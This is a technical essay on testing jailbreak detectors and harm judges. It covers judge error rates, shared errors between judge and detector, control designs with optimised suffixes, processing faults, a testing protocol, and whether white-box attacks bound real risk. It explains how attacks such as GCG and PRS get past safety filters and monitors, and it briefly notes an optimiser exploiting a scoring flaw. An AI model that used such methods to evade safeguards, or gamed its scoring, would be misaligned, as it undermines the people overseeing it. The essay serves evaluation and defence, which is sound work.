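If α is the true share of harmful replies, the share that a judge reports is

reported = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR and FPR are the judge's own true and false positive rates. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, estimated the accuracy of four judges on 596 replies with human labels. HarmBench's classifier recognised 97% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it called harmful really were. Three small general-purpose models with a short set of instructions recognised 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped.

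Gao recommends correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. But precision depends on how many replies are harmful to begin with. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless replies. If only 5% of the replies in a new test are harmful, it will report about 20%. Multiplying by 0.835 gives 17%, more than three times the true rate. Solving the equation above for α gives a better correction:

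α = (reported − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

which returns 5% in this example.

Even this correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between attacks. *CourtGuard* (2026) checks judges against majority votes from a human study and reports that Llama Guard 4 was 87% accurate on AutoDAN, 76% on GCG and 50% on a set labelled "adaptive attacks". A tester therefore needs error rates for the attacks in the test, and preferably for each target model too.

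*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) has the largest set of human labels here. The researchers ran GCG, three other attacks and plain requests against four target models, and people labelled 6,642 of the replies on a five-point scale from harmless to harmful. Four published judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, then labelled the same replies. Their average accuracy was close to chance, at 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another.

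The researchers collected human labels only for replies that another judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already scored as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The figures therefore describe the difficult cases that remain, and don't mean that judges guess at random on all replies. They also can't show how many harmful replies the StrongREJECT judge missed.

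The labels also suggest that about four in five of the successes reported by this first judge were false. The paper counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but prints the percentages the wrong way round, as 78% and 22%. The counts are more plausible because the paper also says that replies became less common at each step from harmless to harmful. Three of the five levels count as harmful, so at most 60% of the replies could have been harmful, which rules out 78%.

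Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful and its errors are independent, an attack with 50 tries per request will appear to succeed on about 39% of requests even if it never produces a harmful reply. Judges also sometimes return no verdict. In their study of layered safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed keep these cases separate from the judge's verdicts. Counting them as failed attacks would hide any that had worked.

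### When the judge resembles the detector

A judge's errors distort a detector test most when the detector makes the same errors. Suppose 100 attacks draw harmful replies and the detector misses 40 of them, so its true recall is 60%. The judge wrongly labels 30 of the harmful replies harmless, and the detector also missed 28 of those 30. The tester then counts 70 successful attacks, of which the detector missed 12, and reports a recall of 83%.

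If the judge's 30 errors were independent of the detector's, about 12 of them would fall among the detector's 40 misses. The tester would then count 70 successful attacks, 28 of them missed by the detector, and get the correct recall of 60%. The measured attack success rate would still be too low.

The extreme case is a tester who uses one model, with one threshold, as both reply detector and judge. The detector then flags every reply that the judge labels harmful, so recall is 100% however bad the model is. If an attack makes the model miss a harmful reply, the tester records that reply as harmless and doesn't count the miss.

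Attacks aimed at a detector can find replies that any similar model would also misread. Gao showed that such errors are easy to find in a judge. Adding 20 tokens, optimized with only 50 steps of GCG, to a harmful reply made HarmBench's classifier call it harmless in 21 of 30 cases. Two people checked 80 replies that had fooled at least one judge in Gao's tests and found all 80 still harmful. A real attacker can't edit the reply and would have to get the target model to write the extra tokens, which is harder.

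Active monitoring in *JailbreaksOverTime* has a similar circularity. It examines a prompt only if OpenAI's moderation system flags the reply, and the paper also names this system as its way of identifying harmful replies. If the system misses a harmful reply, active monitoring skips the prompt, and the test apparently doesn't count that prompt as a working attack. The 95.9% recall on working jailbreaks therefore seems to exclude any jailbreak whose harmful reply the moderation system missed.

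Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. Three of the four judges were right only 17%, 23% and 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had misjudged.

A different bias arises when the attack uses the judge's scores to guide its search, because the search may find harmless replies that the judge wrongly labels harmful. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered prompts per request, is especially prone to this. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. These false successes can make a good reply detector look bad, because when the detector correctly lets a harmless reply through, the tester counts it as a missed attack.

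### Choosing and checking a judge

People should label a sample of the replies in every test, including some that the judge called harmless, since they can't find the attacks it missed by checking only its "harmful" verdicts. The most important replies to sample are those that the judge called harmless and the detector let through, because they include every attack that both missed. If people read 100 replies chosen at random from 1,000 in this group and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful replies is still about 3%, or 30 missed attacks. That could matter a lot in a test with only 40 known successes.

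Human labels contain mistakes too. Gao's two annotators agreed on 75 of 80 replies. In two of the five disagreements, an opening sentence of refusal had misled one annotator about the harmful text that followed. At least two people should label each reply, preferably without knowing which attack was used or the detector's output.

Some tests can avoid most of the judging problem by using goals that a simple program can check. Biswas looked for an emoji or a non-English summary when the injection had asked for one, and ran the same documents without injections to see how often these appeared anyway. *The Jailbreak Tax* uses questions with known answers. Such goals cover only some kinds of harm, but a disguised reply can't make the program mark a wrong answer as correct.

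For other goals, the tester should use one judge to guide the search and another, which the attack never optimises against, to report the results. HarmBench supplies a separate classifier for each purpose and forbids optimising against the reporting one. Some earlier attacks used the same judge for both.

Different judges can still share errors. On *HarmBench*'s human-labelled replies, the search classifier made 51 errors and the reporting classifier 41, with 26 in common. If the errors were independent, about three or four would coincide in a set of roughly 600 replies. *HarmBench* nevertheless concludes that the two classifiers are distinct enough. The search classifier makes 63% of the reporting classifier's errors, so an attack that exploits mistakes in one will often benefit from the same mistakes in the other. Some of the overlap may arise because the search classifier was trained on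 half of the reporting classifier's training data, and doubtful human labels may explain more.

The reporting judge should therefore differ from both the search judge and the detector in its base model and training data. It also helps if the judge isn't the model that wrote the attack prompts. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasive prompts and then judged the replies. It put that attack's success rate on Vicuna at 100%, while the classifier put it at 18%. The classifier may have been too strict, so the gap alone doesn't show that Qwen3-30B favoured its own prompts.

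Two models from the same company may also share training data and tendencies. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which tests a defence that makes models give subtly wrong answers to dangerous questions, acknowledges this problem with its own judges. Both judge families that passed its checks came from OpenAI, so the researchers relied on human labels for independent verification. When the main judge found a fatal flaw in an answer, a subject expert who didn't know its verdicts agreed 85.7% of the time, but the expert was stricter than the judge about the answers it had passed.

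## Controls that show what a detector is detecting

A reliable judge can establish which attacks worked, but a detector may flag them because of features that have little to do with harm. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, published role-play jailbreaks share stock phrases, and attack prompts tend to be longer than ordinary ones. A classifier that responds only to such features can score very well on a standard test.

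Sometimes that is good enough, because ordinary users seldom end a message with 20 unrelated tokens, and a filter for such strings could block GCG with few false alarms. But it is misleading to present the filter's recall on GCG as its recall on jailbreaks in general, because attackers can switch to another form. Jailbreak templates in the style of AutoDAN got past Leong's small DeBERTa detector only 1% of the time, and Leong notes that its training data contained similar templates. GCG got past it in 47 of 100 attempts. The weekly retrained classifier that Piet and colleagues tested flagged only 9–12% of prompts with optimised suffixes, a form that was new to it.

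### The four-cell design

A matched control is a comparison set that differs from the attack set in only one respect. The four-cell design provides several matched controls by separately varying whether the request is harmful and whether it carries an optimised suffix. The table gives invented flag rates for three detectors. The last column includes only suffixes that work on the target model.

| What the detector responds to | Harmless, plain | Harmless, suffix | Harmful, plain | Harmful, suffix |
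|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1% | 2% | 95% | 94% |
| Suffixes | 1% | 93% | 2% | 94% |
| Working attacks | 1% | 3% | 4% | 94% |

Many tests compare only plain harmless requests with harmful requests with a suffix. On those two cells, all three detectors have a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 94%. They differ on the other two cells, where the suffix detector flags harmless requests with gibberish attached, the harm detector flags plain harmful requests, and the detector of working attacks flags neither.

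To summarise the cells, write *p*(*h*, *s*) for the flag rate, where *h* is 1 for harmful requests and *s* is 1 for requests with a suffix, and both are otherwise 0. Then

effect of harm = ½[*p*(1,0) − *p*(0,0) + *p*(1,1) − *p*(0,1)],

effect of suffix = ½[*p*(0,1) − *p*(0,0) + *p*(1,1) − *p*(1,0)],

interaction = *p*(1,1) − *p*(1,0) − *p*(0,1) + *p*(0,0).

The harm detector has an effect of 93 percentage points for harm, 0 for the suffix, and −2 for their interaction. For the suffix detector, these values are 1, 92 and 0. For the detector of working attacks, they are 47, 46 and 88, and the large interaction means that this detector needs harm and a suffix together.

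A detector that flags any harmful request with gibberish attached would produce the same four numbers as one that detects working attacks. To tell them apart, the tester adds harmful requests with suffixes that fail on the target model to the test set. A detector of working attacks should flag few of these, while the other should flag nearly all.

The correct pattern depends on the detector's job. A guard model such as Llama Guard should flag harmful requests with or without a suffix, whereas Prompt Guard 2 and RTV are meant to let plain harmful requests through. The developer should say in advance which cells the detector ought to flag.

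Both rows of requests should use the same suffixes. If the tester ran GCG afresh on harmless requests, the resulting suffixes might look different, because the target model already answers those requests and the search would have little to optimize. Suffixes optimized against the detector are useful for finding out how easily it fails, but the search selected them to lower the detector's score, whatever the detector responds to. Ordinary GCG suffixes are therefore better for finding out what it detects.

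*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) built a large dataset on the same plan, using natural-language jailbreak tactics instead of suffixes. It includes 82,728 harmful requests in jailbreak form and 78,706 harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reuses the four categories for training. The natural-language design suits role-play and similar attacks, but its harmful and harmless prompts are less closely matched than prompts with suffixes can be. A tester can attach the same suffix to both kinds of request, whereas language models rewrote each request in this dataset, so the added wording varies from prompt to prompt.

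#### Results close to the design

Leong's tests of GPT-5.1 as a detector cover three of the four cells. It flagged 6 of 1,000 plain harmless prompts, 0 of 20 harmless prompts with GCG suffixes, and 46 of 49 harmful prompts with them. The nearest evidence for the fourth cell, plain harmful prompts, is that GCG suffixes barely changed the average score of harmful prompts across 20 commercial models. These results fit a detector that responds to harm rather than to suffixes. However, the sample of harmless prompts with suffixes is small, and 0 of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. The suffixes also came from an attack on DeBERTa, so the results show what GPT-5.1 responds to but are weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attack aimed at it.

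In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues trained activation probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using attempts from 35 attack methods. Every request was harmful and half the attempts had succeeded, so a probe that detected only harm would be right 50% of the time. On attack methods included in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three target models and at least 70% accurate for two others. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

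The probes may have partly learned which methods tend to succeed. On Qwen 2.5, for example, the median method worked 10% of the time and the best more than 60%, so recognising the method would help a lot in predicting whether an attempt works. Comparing successful and failed attempts made with the same method would remove that clue.

### Random suffixes

A random suffix has the same length as the optimised one but is made of randomly drawn tokens. Comparing the two on a single detector shows how much of a drop in detection comes from the optimisation. Suppose a detector flags 95% of plain harmful requests, 60% with random suffixes and 40% with GCG suffixes. Of the 55-point drop, 35 points come from adding random tokens and 20 from optimising them.

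In Leong's test of the disagreement alarm between DeBERTa and Llama Guard, the alarm went off on 37 of 49 prompts with GCG suffixes and on 6 with random suffixes of equal length. The average gap between the two models' scores was 0.78 with GCG suffixes and 0.21 with random suffixes.

This rules out a general reaction to gibberish, but random suffixes rarely change DeBERTa's classification, so they would cause little disagreement anyway. Leong's results from other pairs of detectors fit this explanation. Across all six pairs among four detectors, GCG suffixes caused significantly more disagreement than random ones only in the three pairs that included DeBERTa, the detector under attack.

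A stricter control would use random suffixes that do flip DeBERTa's prediction. If one in 200 does, the tester can draw a few hundred for each prompt and keep those that work. If the alarm goes off as often on these suffixes as on GCG's, it is responding to DeBERTa's mistake, regardless of what caused it.

Matching only on length is also a weak control, because GCG may favour different tokens from those a random draw produces. Shuffling the tokens of a GCG suffix changes only their order. Leong tried something similar on the 20 commercial models but shuffled the characters, which also breaks up words. Fifteen models gave shuffled and original suffixes similar scores. The other five, all versions of Claude, rated the shuffled text as more dangerous, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the changed order or the broken words caused this.

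A suffix also always comes last, and position alone can affect whether a model refuses. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned with StruQ to resist prompt injection refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the fine-tuning, it refused 4% of the second questions. StruQ changes the target model rather than adding a detector, but a detector trained on attacks at the end of prompts could similarly learn to flag whatever comes last. Attaching a harmless sentence of the same length as the suffix would reveal this.

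### Familiar prompts and new ones

Detectors can also do well because the test resembles their training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections. When Fomin trained on part of every collection and tested on the rest, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time for testing. On three other models, the drop was between 0.08 and 0.165.

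One likely reason is that many of the collections contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the collection. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's collection was right 96.6% of the time. The probe's false positive rate on the Enron emails, which are ordinary office messages, was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Disabling 14 features that depended on particular collections hardly changed the AUROC, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features caused the drop. Collections with both kinds of prompt also showed a gap.

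Leaving a dataset out of training tests whether a detector works on data from new sources, but as Fomin points out, it doesn't test whether the detector can withstand an attacker who targets it.

Testers usually can't retrain a finished guard model without one of its training collections, so they have to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best model, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

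These figures reflect both the switch to new prompts and a drop in the share of harmless ones, from 500 of the 1,300 public prompts to 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that passes almost everything would do much better on the public set for that reason alone. The last two columns use the published totals to roughly estimate the share of harmful prompts each model caught, given as a range because the paper doesn't say how many of the ten new harmless prompts each model got right.

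| Guard model | Correct, all public | Correct, all new | Caught, harmful public | Caught, harmful new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is almost as large as reported. Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so its 26-point drop nearly disappears.

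Familiarity is only one possible cause of Qwen3Guard's fall. The new prompts are also harder, since many have their purpose hidden behind a business or research setting, while many public ones are open requests. Some labels are also debatable. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard model could reasonably pass. Young says that the results can't prove that the public prompts were in the training data. A closer comparison would use new prompts written in the same style as the public ones, or reworded versions of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught the originals and missed the reworded versions, familiarity would be a much better explanation than difficulty.

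### Harmless prompts that look malicious

A detector's false positive rate on everyday questions is a poor guide to how it handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made such requests by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in published harmful prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Activation probes that had been over 98% accurate in ordinary tests flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts.

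The researchers then had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless prompts to remove the original sentence patterns. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 79% of the prompts derived from AdvBench before rephrasing and 4% after. Since both versions were harmless, the probe must have been responding largely to the phrasing. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases had also done nearly as well as the probes in ordinary tests. But these results may reflect the training data more than probes in general. The harmless training examples came from collections written in a different style, so the probes didn't have to learn to recognize harm.

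Single words can have a similar effect. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI's and Meta's, flagged a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore". Li and colleagues describe a control that compares three versions of each harmless prompt: the original, one with a suspicious word such as "override", and one with an unrelated technical term of similar length. In their tests, a single suspicious word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the unrelated terms had no such effect.

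Zhang and colleagues, who developed the MTK detector, tested eight detectors on harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look malicious. They again set thresholds at a 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts. They also retrained seven of the detectors with such malicious-looking prompts labelled as harmless. They measured recall on ordinary GCG attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Malicious-looking prompts flagged | Recall | Malicious-looking flagged after retraining | Recall after retraining |
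|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% | 99% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| Gradient Cuff | 5% | 12% | 90% | 8% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 71% | 8% | 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 83% | 4% | 80% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 73% | 1% | 41% |
| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% | 95% | 2% | 81% |
| MTK | 5% | 2% | 95% | – | – |

SelfDefend, which has a language model check each prompt, had the highest recall and by far the most false alarms on harmless prompts that look malicious. If such prompts made up 10% of a service's harmless traffic, SelfDefend's overall false positive rate would be about 9% instead of 4%. HSF flagged these prompts almost as often as it flagged real attacks.

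Zhang and colleagues write that false positives rose sharply for most detectors, but in the table the rate rose clearly for only four of the seven established detectors and stayed about the same or fell for HiddenDetect, SaP and SmoothLLM. Malicious-looking prompts made up a quarter of the harmless examples in MTK's reference bank, so its 2% rate is more fairly compared with the retrained versions of the other detectors. Retraining usually lowered recall as well as false positives, most of all for SaP, but it halved SelfDefend's false positives without lowering its recall.

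### Faults in the processing

Some artefacts come from the software that runs the test. In one of Leong's experiments, the program cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the suffix from 4 of 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa then scored those four prompts between 0.75 and 1. A tester who didn't notice the missing suffixes would report that DeBERTa caught 18% of the attacks, when it had caught four plain harmful requests and none of the attacks that were still intact.

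If the deployed detector reads only the first 1,000 characters and the target model reads everything, an attacker can exploit the gap, so the test should reproduce it. The tester can distinguish this from truncation outside the deployed system by saving the exact text that each model received.

Missing scores can distort results even more. Leong asked commercial models to rate prompts from 0 to 1 and limited each reply to 16 tokens. Several reasoning models used up the limit before writing a number, and the program recorded each empty reply as a score of 1. In the initial test, 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt, including the harmless ones, as maximally dangerous. Leong first suspected the models' safety training, but with a limit of 500 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini returned a number every time and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

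The harmless cell revealed that fault, but an intermediate token limit could hide it. Half of o3's replies to harmless prompts contained a score at 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with GCG suffixes needed 117 tokens to reach the same proportion. At 80 tokens, o3 returned a score for only 13% of the harmful prompts, while the fitted curve for harmless prompts is above 99%. A program that records missing scores as dangerous would therefore flag at least 87% of the attacks and raise few false alarms, even though o3 had not rated most of the attacks. If the program recorded missing scores as safe, it would miss at least 87% of the attacks.

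Guard models can fail in other ways that a program may misread. Young found that two of them answered the request instead of classifying it in 11–14% of cases. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% across seven templates that worded the instructions differently, so results from the wrong template may reflect the template more than the detector.

### A protocol for testing a detector

The order below puts cheap checks before expensive attacks, because a fault in the processing or the baseline would invalidate everything that follows.

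1. **Write down the threat model.** State what the attacker can see of the target model and of the detector, how many tries are allowed, what counts as harm, and which of the four cells the detector should flag. This prevents the tester from choosing an easier attacker or a narrower goal after seeing the results.

2. **Fix the detector and its threshold.** Set the threshold on harmless traffic that plays no other part in the test, and measure false positives on the complete system. Otherwise the developer may tune the detector to the attack, or raise recall simply by blocking more users.

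3. **Trace some prompts through the whole system.** Save the text each model receives, confirm that the end of the suffix is still there, and count missing or unreadable outputs separately in each cell. These checks catch truncation, wrong templates and default scores.

4. **Score every request without a suffix.** Record the detector's score and the target model's answer. An attack then gets no credit for a request that the detector already missed or that the model would have answered anyway.

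5. **Run the attack with the detector off.** Keep the working attacks and the failed ones in separate groups, so that a detector can't earn its recall on prompts that the model would have refused.

6. **Fill the four cells.** Use ordinary GCG suffixes and add random or shuffled ones of the same length. A detector that responds only to odd text will flag the harmless requests too.

7. **Add new prompts and malicious-looking harmless ones.** Match the new prompts to the public set in difficulty and in the share that are harmful. They expose reliance on familiar wording, and the malicious-looking ones expose reliance on alarming vocabulary.

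8. **Attack the detector directly.** Use a joint objective with several weights, and at least one method that doesn't need gradients. Borrowed attacks may fail only because nobody designed them for this detector.

9. **Check that the attack is strong enough.** Run it on a deliberately weakened detector, and give it more steps until the success rate levels off. If it can't beat the weakened version, its failure against the real one is poor evidence of robustness.

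10. **Label the replies independently.** Choose a judge that differs from the detector and from the model guiding the search, and have people read a sample that includes replies the judge called harmless. This limits the errors that the judge and the detector share.

11. **Report counts as well as percentages.** Give the number of prompts in every cell, the attack's budget, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, and confidence intervals. Readers can then recompute recall with a different denominator and see when an impressive percentage rests on 20 prompts.

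## What white-box results say about detectors that attackers cannot inspect

A direct gradient attack needs the weights of both the detector and the target model. The developer has these weights, but most people who try to misuse a commercial chatbot don't. The company may also limit how many messages they can send and suspend accounts that keep triggering its detectors. Researchers disagree about how much a gradient test matters for such a service.

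### Whether real attackers use gradients

The case against gradient tests is well developed for network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers can't read a deployed detector's gradients and that outsiders can't query it. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicised "real-world" attacks on machine learning. In some, academics attacked a real system without malice, and others wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goals.

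Defences against gradient attacks cost money and may block more harmless users. By the same argument, if nobody outside the company can run such attacks, the developer would do better to spend the money on account checks or on catching the jailbreaks that people actually share.

All this evidence supports the premise that attackers don't compute gradients. But gradient tests exaggerate the risk only if attackers also can't get similar results without gradients and the provider's limits prevent trial-and-error search. The second condition is more plausible for an intrusion detector than for a chatbot, which has to answer strangers and so gives every user some feedback. Past attacks are also a weak guide to future ones, because attackers had little reason to use gradients while role-play and rewording worked.

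*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which applies GCG to a malware detector, questions whether attackers need gradients. It describes an attacker who follows the same procedure but picks candidate changes at random. On this view, the gradient mainly reduces the number of candidates the attacker has to try.

### When secrecy fails

Supporters of white-box tests reply that a detector's weights can leak, just as its design can, and that some detectors are public. Anyone can download Llama Guard or Prompt Guard 2, so if a company uses one of them unchanged, attackers who guess which one have white-box access to it.

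Even when a probe is secret, the target model's weights may be public. An attacker can then download the model, compute the activations that the secret probe reads, train a similar probe and attack that one with gradients. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is an example. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, evaluated it shortly before the planned release of its weights in July 2026. Its licence allows people to use, modify and distribute it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Companies build probes for such models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 report by the company Goodfire on cyber monitors in production for Kimi K3.

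Someone who can run the model privately doesn't need to fool the detector, because the private copy doesn't have one. Open weights therefore matter most when the attacker needs to use a copy that someone else hosts. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker wants to take over another person's assistant and has to get past the hosted system's detector. People who can't afford the hardware for a very large model also have to use a hosted copy.

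Supporters also argue that white-box tests are useful even if the detector stays secret, because they put an upper limit on the risk. They reason that an attacker who knows less can't do better than one who knows everything. This is true of the best possible attacks, but testers can't measure those.

### Why a gradient test is not an upper bound

The best possible white-box attack succeeds at least as often as the best attack without gradients, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and copy any other attack. But a tester who runs one gradient search measures only that search's success rate, which may be lower than that of the best white-box attack. Attackers without gradients may therefore exceed the measured rate. If GCG succeeds on 7% of requests, an attacker without gradients might still succeed on 40%.

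Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, provide evidence that this happens. They gave five attacks the same limits on computation and on how unnatural a prompt could look. For the second limit, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and used the counts to estimate *P*(*b* | *a*), the probability that token *b* follows token *a*. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens *w*₁, …, *w*₈ is then

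(∏ᵢ₌₂⁸ 1/*P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*ᵢ₋₁))^(1/7).

A prompt was allowed only if every such window had a perplexity below 38,276, meaning that the geometric mean of its next-token probabilities was above about 1 in 38,000. The researchers chose this limit so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. This filter is a simple gibberish detector, and it applies the same test to attacks on different models because it doesn't depend on the target model.

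The table shows success rates on 300 harmful requests with Llama 2 7B. PRS puts the request in a fixed template with a suffix, changes the suffix at random, and keeps each change that lowers the loss. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 63% | 0% | 37% |
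| GCG | 36% | 0% | 24% |
| BEAST | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| PAIR | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 1% | 1% | 0% |

With the filter in place, the adapted random search (PRS) beat the adapted GCG on 10 of 11 target models. On average, PRS succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 22%. Some of this difference may come from PRS's template, which GCG didn't use. A white-box attacker could add the template to GCG, but a tester who ran only standard GCG would have underestimated what an attacker could do without gradients.

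PRS also did better with the filter than without it. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 16% of requests with no filter and 28% when adapted to the filter. The filter can't strengthen the best possible attack, because every prompt that passes it was also available without it. The original search must therefore have missed many prompts that worked. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the model may treat rare tokens as a sign of a jailbreak, in which case the filter steered the search towards better candidates.

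PRS needs the target model's token probabilities but not its gradients. The results therefore apply to an attacker with score-only access, but may not apply to one who sees only text. The success of human attackers in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran is stronger evidence for text-only access.

A white-box test can also lead to an overestimate of the risk, because attackers who cannot inspect the detector may be unable to find the same weakness with the resources they are willing to use.

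### What an attack costs

A tester can report how much computation an attack needs as well as how often it succeeds. Boreiko and colleagues allowed each attack 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In one example on Llama 2 7B, PRS needed 10¹⁴ operations without the filter and 6 × 10¹⁵ with it, a 60-fold increase. On a GPU that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that attack would take a third of a second without the filter and 20 seconds with it, while using the full budget would take about nine hours.

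A stricter filter stopped more attacks but also rejected ten times as much natural text. When the researchers lowered the share of natural text that had to pass from 99.9% to 99%, PRS succeeded on less than 25% of a sample of 50 requests.

Researchers have since measured attack effort in other units, such as search steps, for which Derya and Sunar reported a 13-fold increase for RTV. For a closed service, the number of queries is often more useful, because the provider can limit queries but can't limit computation on the attacker's own machines. Alfano and colleagues compared how many queries two attackers needed against Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. An AI agent that chose its own tactics succeeded on half of 100 harmful goals within 30 queries per goal, while PAIR needed 131. With 256 queries, the agent succeeded on 84% and PAIR on 54%. The agent could also return to an earlier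 point in a conversation and try again, which a commercial service may not allow.

The protection from a higher cost depends partly on how often the attacker has to pay it. If a search costs $500 in computing and each new request needs its own search, many attackers will give up. But if one $500 search produces a template that works on most requests and 10,000 people copy it, the cost per person is 5 cents.

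How far white-box results apply to a hidden detector also depends on what limits the attacker's search. An attacker with the weights can search privately, so a search that takes a week instead of an hour only delays the attack. An attacker who has to query a monitored service risks being caught during the search. Suppose each query has a 10% chance of being flagged, and the provider suspends an account after one flag. An attack that needs 30 queries on a single account has only a 4% chance of finishing, so an attacker who has to start over after each suspension would need about 24 accounts on average. If the attacker can continue the same search from a new account, 30 queries cause three suspensions on average, and about four accounts are enough. Suspensions therefore work much better if the provider can also recognise the same person, or the same search, across accounts.

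Delay can still be valuable. A week-long search is a real obstacle if the developer retrains the detector every few days and the old attacks then stop working. But the tester has to show this by rerunning the search from the old attacks rather than from scratch.

### How developers test their probes

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, has commercially deployed an activation probe that screens exchanges before a classifier that uses more compute. Developers can compute gradients through their own probes and target models, so they can run white-box tests on detectors they keep secret, but their published tests have mostly used other methods.

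Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their Gemini probes with two kinds of attack. The first applied published jailbreaks, such as a ready-made GCG suffix, to a set of harmful requests about cyberattacks. These attacks were static, and nobody had optimised them against the probe. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a story. A judge checked that the model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request, so that a rewrite could not count as a success just because it had become harmless.

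| Detector | Missed, published jailbreaks | Missed, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a detector | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The probe looked better than Flash on the published jailbreaks and much worse on the stories. Flash flagged 14% of the harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 7% for the probe.

At first, the attacking model had ten turns per request and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. Kramár and colleagues compared this with simply repeating the first turn. If the first turn succeeded in *M* of *N* runs, they estimated the chance of at least one success in *T* independent tries as

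1 − (1 − *M*/*N*)ᵀ.

Repetition did better than feedback for every *T* above 1, even though this formula tends to underestimate the success of repetition slightly when *N* = 20. The researchers therefore dropped the extra turns. They then improved the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises a program or prompt and keeps the versions that score best. This raised the success rate of a single turn from 20% to 26%. In some early runs, AlphaEvolve instead produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, which a flaw in the scoring counted as a success.

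The attacker's instructions were tuned to get past a monitor, but the paper reports no gradient attack on the probe. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Alfano and colleagues published a similar evaluation in November 2026. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads Beam's activations at every token to detect both harmful requests and harmful help. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, and it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in new sessions.

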